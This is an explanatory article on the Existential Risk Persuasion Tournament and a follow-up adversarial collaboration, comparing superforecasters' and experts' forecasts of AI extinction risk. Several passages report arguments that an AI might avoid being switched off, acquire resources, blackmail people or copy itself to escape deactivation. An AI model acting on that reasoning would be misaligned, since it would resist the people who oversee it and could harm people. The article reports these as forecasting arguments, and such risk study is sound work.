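# Superforecasters and domain experts on AI extinction risk: the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

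## The 2022 tournament and what the two groups forecast

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a four-month forecasting exercise about threats to human survival, chiefly nuclear war, pathogens and artificial intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the economist Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg, held it from June to October 2022. FRI paid both experts on these risks and "superforecasters" (generalists with a proven record of accurate prediction) to forecast and to argue with each other. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

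Tetlock and his colleagues identified superforecasters in earlier government-funded tournaments. They asked people to forecast things like foreign elections, the price of gold or the chance of protests in some country, and picked out those whose probabilities proved most accurate over a year or two. The superforecasters' record covers mostly geopolitical and economic questions that were resolved soon afterwards. AI researchers tend to know a lot about the technology but have no measured forecasting record. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explained the reasoning behind the tournament and listed finding the right mix of generalists and specialists among the problems they had not solved.

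Risk estimates were also scarce. Karger describes the project's origins in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had published a widely cited table of risk estimates in *The Precipice*, but they were one person's opinion. Karger and Tetlock looked for a systematic survey covering several risks at once and found none.

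The tournament had 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 worked on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 on biological risk, 12 on nuclear risk and 9 on climate. About 500 people had applied, and FRI's analysts screened them by publications and work history. Karger calls the result a convenience sample of experts willing to give four months to the exercise.

### Four stages

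In the first stage, each participant gave probabilities and written reasons without seeing anyone else's. FRI then put superforecasters into teams with each other and experts into teams that mixed all the domains, and the members discussed the questions online and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, each superforecaster team merged with an expert team and debated the questions again. In the last stage, the teams read other teams' forecasts and discussions, and everyone could revise once more. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024), which used the tournament's pathogen forecasts, reports that participants typically put in dozens of hours.

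Everyone had to answer the core questions on catastrophe and extinction, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-range ones, such as the cost of the largest AI training run by 2024. To reward persuasion, FRI paid cash prizes to the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. Avital Morris, writing with FRI about its plans for further research, puts the written output at more than five million words.

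### Paying people for forecasts of 2100

For questions about 2024 and 2030 FRI could pay on what actually happened. It set grant money aside in escrow and promised bonuses in those two years under a proper scoring rule, which is a formula that gives people their best expected score when they state the probability they really hold. The Brier score is the usual example. The penalty is the squared distance between the stated probability *p* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who believes the chance is *q* expects a penalty of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², and this is smallest at *p* = *q*. Shading the number in either direction only costs money. (Some of these questions have since come due. The organisers found no correlation between short-range accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What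 did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*)

Paying forecasters for accuracy doesn't work for questions about 2100, because a small bonus 78 years away gives little incentive. FRI instead used reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for how well they predict other groups' forecasts. On each long-range question, participants gave their own probability and predicted what the superforecasters and the experts in that domain would each answer, and only the two predictions affected their pay.

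Two hypothetical participants, Ann and Ben, predict each group's median forecast for AI extinction by 2100. Ann predicts 1% for superforecasters and 5% for experts, while Ben predicts 0.5% and 4%. The actual medians are 0.38% and 3%. If the penalty is squared error in percentage points, a simple choice for illustration, Ann's is 0.62² + 2² ≈ 4.4 and Ben's is 0.12² + 1² ≈ 1.0, so Ben does better. His payment would be the same whether he privately thought the risk was 30% or one in a billion.

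Karger and colleagues give a game-theoretic reason why this should produce honest thinking about the risk itself. If forecasters must predict the answers of careful, accurate people, their best strategy is to work through the problem as those people would, and when everyone does this, nobody gains by doing something else. The organisers have to prevent other stable outcomes, such as collusion or a shared lazy guess. A study Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris offers some experimental support. It split 1,500 members of the public into three groups of 500 to answer short-range questions. One group gave its opinions unpaid, one was paid for accuracy, and one was paid for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both beat the unpaid one. The researchers could check these forecasts against known answers, which is not yet possible for forecasts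 about 2100.

The headline medians are mainly participants' personal probabilities, which carried no direct payment. FRI's post on the AI results, written with Rose Hadshar, lists incentives among the tournament's advantages over ordinary expert surveys. For the long-range forecasts that advantage is indirect, because the incentives gave people a reason to think hard about the question before they recorded their own view.

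### The medians

Karger recalls spending about six months on definitions, because earlier writing had used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to human extinction. For the extinction question, participants estimated the probability that AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by the end of 2030, 2050 and 2100. The catastrophe question had a lower threshold, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years because of AI. Parallel questions on pathogens, which Clancy quotes, had a 1% threshold and counted deaths among humans "alive at the beginning of the period".

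These are the final medians that Hadshar reports:

| Question | Group | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

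The size of the disagreement depends on how it is measured. For extinction by 2030, the experts' probability is 200 times the superforecasters', though both are tiny. For extinction by 2100, the ratio falls to about eight, but the gap grows to 2.6 percentage points. Karger thinks both measures are useful. A cost-benefit calculation multiplies the probability by the size of the loss, so an eightfold difference in probability becomes an eightfold difference in expected loss. For someone who wants to keep the risk of catastrophe below, say, 5%, the absolute level matters, and the two groups' forecasts fall on opposite sides of that threshold.

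For 2100, dividing each group's median extinction forecast by its median catastrophe forecast gives about 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts. This is only a rough guide, because a ratio of medians can differ from the median of individual forecasters' ratios. But it suggests that the groups disagree mostly about whether AI will kill hundreds of millions of people at all, and that they hold fairly similar views on how often such a disaster would go on to kill nearly everyone.

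The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction through nuclear war by 2100 was 0.074%, and the nuclear experts' was about 0.55%. This gap of about half a percentage point is much smaller than the gap on AI, but the experts' figure is about seven times the superforecasters', nearly the same ratio as on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (July 2023) reports that, in percentage points, the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. For extinction from any cause, superforecasters gave 1% and experts of all kinds gave 6%. For catastrophe from any cause, they gave 9% and 20%.

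Both groups put the chance of extinction by 2100 from asteroids, solar flares and other dangers not caused by humans at about 0.004%. Karger takes this as evidence against the idea that experts just give higher numbers whatever the topic. That seems right, but this is also the only category of risk with a long physical record to start from, and the experts' forecasts for the other risks are several times higher than the superforecasters'.

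Superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause mass death. Their median forecast for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was 4%, almost double their figure for AI. But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction.

### Four months of argument

FRI had expected the groups to converge. At the first stage, when everyone worked alone, the median forecasts for AI extinction by 2100 were 0.5% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts. The final medians were 0.38% and 3%. The experts' median halved, which may reflect persuasion, and the gap in percentage points roughly halved too. But the superforecasters' median also fell, away from the experts', so the experts' median only went from twelve times the superforecasters' to about eight times.

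Karger is wary of reading much into even this change. It is statistically significant by the conventional test only if one treats the forecasts as independent, and the participants had spent months talking to each other. News about AI during those months may also have shifted opinions. In addition, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the final figures may understate how far full participation would have moved people. Karger guesses that those who left would not have changed their minds much.

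In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the results, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude that "neither side materially moved the other's views". Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, remembers some in which experts based their forecasts on Ord's book and superforecasters replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence, after which neither got any further. In others, someone pointed out a forgotten fact and the other person changed their forecast. A follow-up study in 2023 examined why the second kind of exchange had so little effect on the big questions.

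### What the teams argued

Each team had to write up the main arguments its members had made on both sides. The low forecasters mainly doubted that sufficiently powerful AI would arrive in time and argued that killing everybody would be very difficult. On timing, several teams noted that many experts thought deep learning would need a further breakthrough, and that predictions of human-level AI had a history of failing. On the difficulty of killing everybody, one team observed that about two million people live in the Sahara and that perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes, twice the number that would have to survive to avoid extinction. The low forecasters argued that an AI at war with its human rivals would have little reason to hunt such people down, and another team compared them to raccoons, which no one would expect an AI to exterminate. They also expected the world's armies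 to fight back.

The high forecasters pointed to the speed of recent progress. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could do simple arithmetic that nobody had programmed into it, and they thought larger models might develop other unexpected abilities. An AI good enough to do AI research might improve itself faster than anyone could follow. They listed engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons, control of supply chains, and technologies no one has thought of yet as means an AI could use to cause extinction. They also argued that an AI might kill people without having that as its goal, for example by acting against them to avoid being switched off, or by lowering the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding.

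The teams also split over human behaviour, including whether governments and companies would hand critical systems to AI. Forecasters with lower risk estimates expected caution and regulation, and some help from AI in making AI safe. Those with higher estimates expected the gains in efficiency to be too tempting, and thought one careless developer might be enough to cause disaster.

The difficulty of killing remote populations is probably the most concrete argument the low forecasters offered, and it is relevant to the 5,000 threshold. It applies much less to a catastrophe that kills one person in ten, yet the experts' forecast on that question was still nearly six times the superforecasters'. The difficulty of killing almost everyone therefore cannot be the main source of the gap. Most of it must come from disagreements about whether powerful AI arrives, whether it turns out hostile or careless,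 and whether people give it control.

### How much timelines explain

The first explanation is the simplest to check. If superforecasters gave low probabilities only because they expected powerful AI to arrive late or never, the two groups should agree when both assume that it arrives.

On some measures, the two groups did not differ much about when advanced AI would arrive. The median expert expected "advanced AI", which FRI defined by a long list of capabilities, in 2046, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2060. For an AI system that had written three *New York Times* bestsellers, the dates were 2038 and 2050. The groups differed more on economic growth. Experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Many superforecasters seem to have expected very capable AI but a fairly ordinary economy.

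After the tournament, FRI ran a survey that asked about the risk of extinction if artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arisen by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or a transformation of comparable depth. A second version assumed "transformative AI" (TAI), defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. Superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance of arising by 2070 and TAI a 3.75% chance. The table compares their survey answers with the same respondents' tournament forecasts.

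| Median forecast of extinction | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts (21–23) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From AI by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| By 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2100, given TAI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| By 2200, given TAI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

Conditional on AGI, the superforecasters' estimate rises more than fourfold and the experts' threefold. The ratio of the experts' estimate to the superforecasters' falls from about nine to six, but the gap in percentage points widens. On this comparison, different expectations about when AGI arrives explain only a small part of the disagreement over this century. The TAI row gives more support to the timelines explanation, with a ratio of three, and by 2200 the groups are within a factor of about two. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about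 how soon a disaster would follow the arrival of such AI.

These results are tentative. Only 21 to 23 AI experts answered, so a few people could shift a median. The questions also differed. The tournament question was about extinction caused by AI and counted a fall below 5,000 people as extinction, while the survey question was about "human extinction", with no cause or threshold specified. Respondents may well have assumed that AI was the cause. But their answers conditional on AGI, 1% and 6%, match the figures that superforecasters and experts gave in the tournament for extinction from all causes. If people took the survey question literally, the assumption of AGI barely changed their forecasts, and the fourfold rise comes mostly from counting other dangers.

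The two groups disagreed much less about how to allocate money and researchers. Before and after the tournament, FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, assign 100 new researchers, and spend $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time, except that after the tournament superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters thought AI risk was underfunded at current spending levels, even though they thought nuclear risk should have the larger total budget.

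## The 2023 study of why the groups disagree

Readers and participants have offered several reasons why the tournament's months of argument changed so few minds. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many forecasters "hadn't really encountered arguments about AI extinction before", and that a couple of months was too short to absorb them while discussing a dozen other questions. Damien Laird's post-mortem described teams posting fewer comments and messages as the tournament went on. Peter McCluskey, a participant, admitted that he had spent so long on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, that he had forgotten some smart people thought recent progress was mostly hype, and he was unprepared to argue with them. He also hadn't noticed anyone with much expertise in machine learning. If these explanations are right, better-prepared people with more time should disagree less.

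In April and May 2023, FRI ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence would settle it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) describes the study. The journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis*.

### Two camps of eleven

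The skeptic camp consisted of nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned camp consisted of 11 experts whom FRI expected to put that chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the study, recommended some of them, and others came through the effective altruism community, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. FRI chose the camps because they disagreed strongly, so the gap between them should not be used to estimate the gap between superforecasters and experts in general.

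The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with world output below $1 trillion a year or fewer than a million people alive.

The work lasted eight weeks. Participants debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other camp, where each had to summarise the other's view. The skeptics also read *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why AI might transform the world, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

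The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned camp's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but the skeptics' arguments seem to explain little of the decline. Three of the six said governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than they had expected, in the months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Another had learned that the arrival of *Homo sapiens* was less deadly for other human species than they had thought. One gave more weight to AI taking over without killing everyone, and one gave no reason.

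Five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them. One skeptic saw about a 50% chance of changing their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards, and realised that this meant the forecast was already too low. They raised it a hundredfold, to 0.0001%.

### Understanding the other side

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four hypotheses about the disagreement. One, which readers had proposed, was that the camps had not engaged enough or did not understand each other. At the end of the project, all participants listed the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants described the skeptics' case much as the skeptics did, including that extinction would require many things to go wrong and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. The skeptics also described the concerned participants' case well, including the difficulty of alignment (making AI systems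 pursue the goals their developers intend).

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary post noticed that the skeptics had not listed the argument that *survival* would require many things to go right. The full report quotes only one concerned participant making this argument in the survey, so the omission may not mean much.

Rosenberg and colleagues call these results "moderate evidence" against the engagement hypothesis in their summary and "strong evidence" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because people can summarise an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, and some participants complained that the other camp misunderstood them. Much of the extra effort also went into exposing skeptics to the case for concern, and the concerned camp put in less than half as many hours as the skeptics. But the results do count against Alexander's explanation,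 since these skeptics had spent weeks on the arguments and their median barely moved.

Participants in this kind of study also fail to converge fairly often. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers scholars who had taken part in such studies. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated.

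### The search for cruxes

The camps may have disagreed because they expected different things from AI over the next few years. If so, some nearer-term question should be a crux, meaning its answer would change people's estimates of the long-term risk. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 ideas, and FRI turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all about events by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of them and about an hour each on four. For each question, they gave the probability of the event and the probability of existential catastrophe if it happened. The researchers calculated the probability of catastrophe if it did not.

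They scored each question by its value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. Let *u* be the forecaster's current probability of catastrophe and *c* the probability of the crux event. The probability of catastrophe becomes *u*₁ if the event happens and *u*₀ if it doesn't. Then:

value of information = *c* · D(*u*₁, *u*) + (1 − *c*) · D(*u*₀, *u*)

D(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

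The logarithms are base 10. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, it is the average penalty for still forecasting *q* when the right probability has become *p*.

For example, a concerned participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of a crux event at 20%. If the event happens, their forecast falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7%. The weighted average is still 25%, because a consistent forecaster can't expect to move in a particular direction. The two values of D are about 0.054 and 0.0025, so the value of information is 0.2 × 0.054 + 0.8 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.013. For the same person, learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen has a value of 0.244, so the crux has about 5% of the value of certainty.

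This is roughly what the median concerned participant got from their own best question. The median skeptic got nearly 10% from theirs. The logarithmic scale makes these percentages look small. In the example, the answer would move the forecast by an average of 7.5 percentage points, a fifth of the 37.5 points the oracle would move it.

The two camps wanted to know different things. The table shows median answers to some of the higher-scoring questions.

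| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: catastrophe if it happens | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: catastrophe if it happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Chosen experts agree on a solution in principle to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
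| The median tournament superforecaster gives AI at least a 5% chance of causing extinction | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| AI decides or heavily influences an election on its own initiative | 2% | 20% | 0.3% | 1% |

For each camp, the most informative question about 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The alignment researchers' opinions were 2.4% as informative as an oracle for the median concerned participant and uninformative for the median skeptic. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated a change of mind as a sign of new evidence, which seems more likely than simple deference. Some much-discussed questions were uninformative for the median member of either camp, including whether US economic growth would average 4% and whether the government would require testing of AI systems before release.

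### The best shared crux

A question can be informative to both camps and still leave them just as far apart. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also calculated a value of discrimination for each pair of participants, which measures how much closer the answer should bring them. If the pair's forecasts are *a* and *b*, their disagreement is J(*a*, *b*) = D(*a*, *b*) + D(*b*, *a*), and:

value of discrimination = J(*a*, *b*) − [*c* · J(*a*₁, *b*₁) + (1 − *c*) · J(*a*₀, *b*₀)]

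As before, the subscripts 1 and 0 mark forecasts for the cases where the event happens and where it doesn't. The pair usually disagree about *c* as well, so the researchers combined their two probabilities by taking the geometric mean of the odds. A negative result means the answer should increase the pair's disagreement. The question about alignment researchers increased the median pair's disagreement by about 10%.

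The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Counting the ten-minute and one-hour versions together, this forecast was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs.

The median pair on this question were a skeptic with the alias Blake, at 0.2%, and a concerned participant called Yael, at 22.9%. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which combine to about 22%. If evaluators report these abilities, Yael goes up to 30.5% and Blake barely moves, so the gap widens to about 30 points. If they don't, Yael goes down to 19.4% and the gap narrows to about 19 points. The expected disagreement falls by 5.35%, which Rosenberg and colleagues translate into a fall from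 22.7 points to about 21.5. (They apply the percentage from the logarithmic measure to the gap in points. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives 21.7.)

So the expected narrowing comes from the case where evaluators find nothing and Yael becomes less worried. It also depends heavily on the combined probability of the finding. The expected narrowing would disappear if the finding were as likely as Yael thinks (31.5%) and grow to almost 10% if it were as likely as Blake thinks (15%).

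Concerned participants also disagreed about what the finding would mean. Some would worry more because dangerous AI had come sooner, and others would worry less because evaluators had detected it. One skeptic, James, pointed out that a model might have the three abilities only in a very weak form. Under the question's terms, the evaluators would decide what counted as effective.

There is a limit to how much the answer to any question about 2030 could change forecasts. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%. The years to 2030 are also a small part of the time to 2100. But later dates did not help much in a companion study, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, wrote 75 questions and had eight superforecasters rate them.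 The best question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 with an ineffectual response. On average, it was rated 6.3% as informative as knowing the outcome for certain. The researchers also found, tentatively, that experts cared more than superforecasters about questions on alignment.

The conditional forecasts may not be reliable. One question described two AI disasters, the second deadlier or costlier than the first. Concerned participants' median probability of existential catastrophe if this happened was 37% after ten minutes' thought, but 17% after an hour. They also often predicted that new AI policies would barely affect their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the study because of policy and public attention. The results probably show fairly well which subjects each camp cares about, but they are a weaker guide to how much anyone will change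 their estimate in 2030.

### The next thousand years

The evidence is better for the third hypothesis, that the camps expected different things in the longer run. They agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive this century. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But when FRI asked when AI would displace humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future", the skeptics' median answer was 2450, with three answering "never", while the concerned camp's median was 2045.

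The skeptics gave several reasons for this long delay. The last few percent of tasks might take AI a long time to master, as they have with self-driving cars. Physical skills, which an AI would need to gain control of resources, might lag well behind cognitive ones. Concerned participants replied that an AI could act through computer systems and people it had bribed or blackmailed. The skeptics also argued that people might decide not to use such AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median skeptic gave this a 20% chance, compared with 4% for the concerned camp.

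The groups also disagreed about what goals an advanced AI would have. Many concerned participants believed in instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an intelligent agent reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. They argued that humans would be a threat or an obstacle to such an AI. The skeptics thought this was possible but undemonstrated. They said that only a small share of possible goals require anyone's death, that violence and deception have serious drawbacks, and that an AI trained on human data would probably learn human values.

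At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, AI halving the world's population, and AI reducing the median person's well-being below 4 out of 10.

| Median forecast of at least one bad outcome | Skeptics | Concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
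| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

Over the full thousand years, the camps' total forecasts are close, and Rosenberg and colleagues take this as substantial evidence that much of the disagreement is about timing. But the totals combine extinction with milder outcomes. For the years before 2100, the median forecasts for the separate kinds of extinction add up to about 0.05% for the skeptics and 15.5% for the concerned. For the milder outcomes, they add up to 7.5% and 8%. Medians don't strictly add, so this is a rough calculation, but it suggests that the camps nearly agree about the milder harms this century and that their disagreement is almost entirely about extinction. The similar thousand-year totals may therefore conceal some disagreement about which outcomes are likely.

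The main question leaves out many AI takeovers. If an AI seized control but left a few million people alive, or even everyone, this would not count as an existential catastrophe unless the economy also collapsed. FRI included a check question on whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median forecasts were 1% for the skeptics and 32% for the concerned camp. The skeptics' figure is about eight times their final forecast for existential catastrophe, so the definition did matter to them, but the gap between the camps in percentage points is larger than on the main question. As in the tournament, the disagreement can't just be about whether a few people survive. The check question still misses takeovers without mass death. The forecasts of when AI displaces humans cover some of these, and the camps are 405 years apart on that question, although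 some participants did not think such a change would necessarily be bad.

The camps were even more clearly divided on whether economic growth would exceed 15% in a single year, which was the definition of TAI in FRI's earlier survey. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance of this by 2070, and the median skeptic gave 2%. The highest forecast from a skeptic was below the lowest from a concerned participant. When participants assumed such growth, their median probabilities of existential catastrophe were 26% for the concerned camp and 0.5% for the skeptics, so agreeing on growth would not bring the camps together either. Across both camps, ten participants thought this growth would mean a higher risk, eight thought it would mean a lower one because it would suggest that people could control powerful AI, and four saw no difference.

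### Different starting points

The last hypothesis was that the disagreement comes from broader views about how the world works. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that detailed theories about the future usually fail. The concerned camp started from what has happened when a more intelligent species arrived, such as the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans reached them. Both camps accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humans would keep living safely alongside something smarter.

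A concerned participant called Teshi described the difference as one between "default-success" and "default-failure" reasoning. Skeptics list the events needed for extinction and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people do the same with the events needed for survival. If either list has five steps with an even chance each, the product is about 3%, which a skeptic would take as the chance of extinction and a concerned person as the chance of survival. The arithmetic doesn't determine which list to start with, and this may be why the camps could repeat each other's arguments accurately without being persuaded.

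Rosenberg and colleagues also found the concerned camp more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's post doubted that this was a general difference in worldview. One asked whether the concerned camp also reasons this way about other subjects, since doing so only for AI may be special pleading. Another suggested that the style of argument follows from the position, because someone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why, usually with theory, while someone who expects continuity can point to the historical record.

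Either objection could be right, since the study covered only AI. The worldview hypothesis is the least tested of the four. It is based on the researchers' reading of what participants wrote and said. The researchers would like to find out whether the same difference appears in other debates, and whether people who put more trust in theoretical arguments forecast better or worse.

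## Arguments over which group deserves more weight

Nobody can score forecasts about 2100 yet, so people who want to use the tournament's results, which FRI published in July 2023, have had to decide whose forecasts to trust.

### The superforecasters' record

The usual argument for giving superforecasters more weight is their record of accurate forecasts. In the interview Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said ordinary people in the earlier government-funded tournaments matched, and perhaps beat, specialists in some subjects. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) reject all existing forecasts of human extinction from AI. But they say anyone who uses such forecasts should prefer the superforecasters', because training in combining different kinds of information and avoiding common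 biases has made generalists more accurate than specialists.

Hadshar replies that there is little evidence of this accuracy on technical subjects, over long periods, or for unprecedented events. Michael Dickens, in *Is it so much to ask*, cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser, who found no good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods can also do so over long ones. Dickens also cites an analysis of Metaculus, a forecasting website, whose predictions are less accurate the further away the outcome is. These objections weaken the case for giving superforecasters more weight, but the experts have no long-range record either.

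Readers of FRI's posts argued about how much skill at geopolitical forecasting should count. One thought it would transfer badly to powerful AI, because wars and elections have many more precedents and are more familiar to most people from an early age. Another replied that extinction by a hostile AI would involve a struggle with humanity, and that people who build language models have no special insight into how such a struggle would end.

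A second argument for the low numbers comes from reciprocal scoring, in which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) paid people for predicting other groups' forecasts. Among both superforecasters and experts, those who best predicted other groups' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk, and FRI reports the same pattern for risks from every source.

| Group | AI extinction | AI catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
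| All superforecasters (88) | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Top fifth of superforecasters (16) | 0.088% | 1.82% |
| All AI experts (29–30) | 3% | 12% |
| Top fifth of AI experts (5) | 0.24% | 3% |

If good reciprocal scores are a sign of good judgement, the best experts largely agree with the superforecasters. There is some evidence that people who score well also make more accurate short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether this holds for long-range forecasts.

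Superforecasters also scored better than experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so they may simply know how the others think.

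That doesn't explain why the better-scoring experts gave lower estimates than other experts. People may start from their own opinion when they guess someone else's. An expert who thought the risk was 0.3% could easily predict the superforecasters' median, while one who thought it was 30% had to imagine a very different view. A low estimate would then help an expert score well without being any more accurate. Five experts are also too few to support much of a conclusion.

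The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published two reviews of the tournament report in 2024, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. According to an AI-assisted comparison that the Unjournal later posted, the evaluators wanted more statistical metrics and inference, and the journal version of the report did not add them.

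In that journal version, Karger and colleagues give a psychological explanation for why nobody converged. Ideal reasoners examining the same evidence should have moved closer together, but people who look for support for their existing beliefs would not, especially when they face little risk of an embarrassing result. Karger and colleagues say the strongest proponents of AI risk fit this description. These proponents' forecasts were particularly extreme on long-range questions but not on short-range ones, and they overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

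The first finding is weak evidence, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous in 2060 needn't expect anything unusual by 2024. Karger himself says that a flat line and an exponential curve are hard to tell apart near the start. The second finding and the reciprocal scores should not count as separate evidence, because anyone who overestimates other people's forecasts will be bad at predicting them. Superforecasters also won't face embarrassment if their forecasts for 2100 are wrong.

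### The experts' knowledge and recruitment

In FRI's survey, 44% of the experts reported more than 200 hours of work on existential risk in the previous year, compared with 11% of superforecasters. Karger says there is reason to defer to people close to AI research if the field is changing too fast for anyone else to follow. But 200 hours is about five working weeks, and more than half the experts had done no more than that. The 44% figure also covers all 80 experts, including those on nuclear war and climate.

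The main reply is that the way FRI recruited the experts probably raised their median estimate of the risk. FRI contacted university departments, company laboratories and organisations working on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many effective altruists work on AI risk because they already think it is high.

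Karger would prefer to start from a defined population, as the research group AI Impacts does when it surveys authors in the field. In its 2022 survey, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI reached a high level. So people outside the group FRI recruited have also given estimates like the experts'. But only about 17% of those invited replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply.

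Another possible selection effect is that the experts who joined were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including AI extinction. One reader noted that a four-month tournament is a normal hobby for a superforecaster but a strange commitment for an expert, and saw the experts' much higher dropout rate as a sign that many of them had second thoughts about joining. The experts who dropped out could also have been too busy to continue.

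Karger describes a selection bias in the opposite direction. The most worried experts may have skipped the tournament to spend those months reducing the risks. Three superforecasters declined the invitation because they thought the experts were wrong and said they would rather do crossword puzzles. If these cases are typical, the real gap between the groups would be wider than the tournament found. Nobody has measured which bias is larger.

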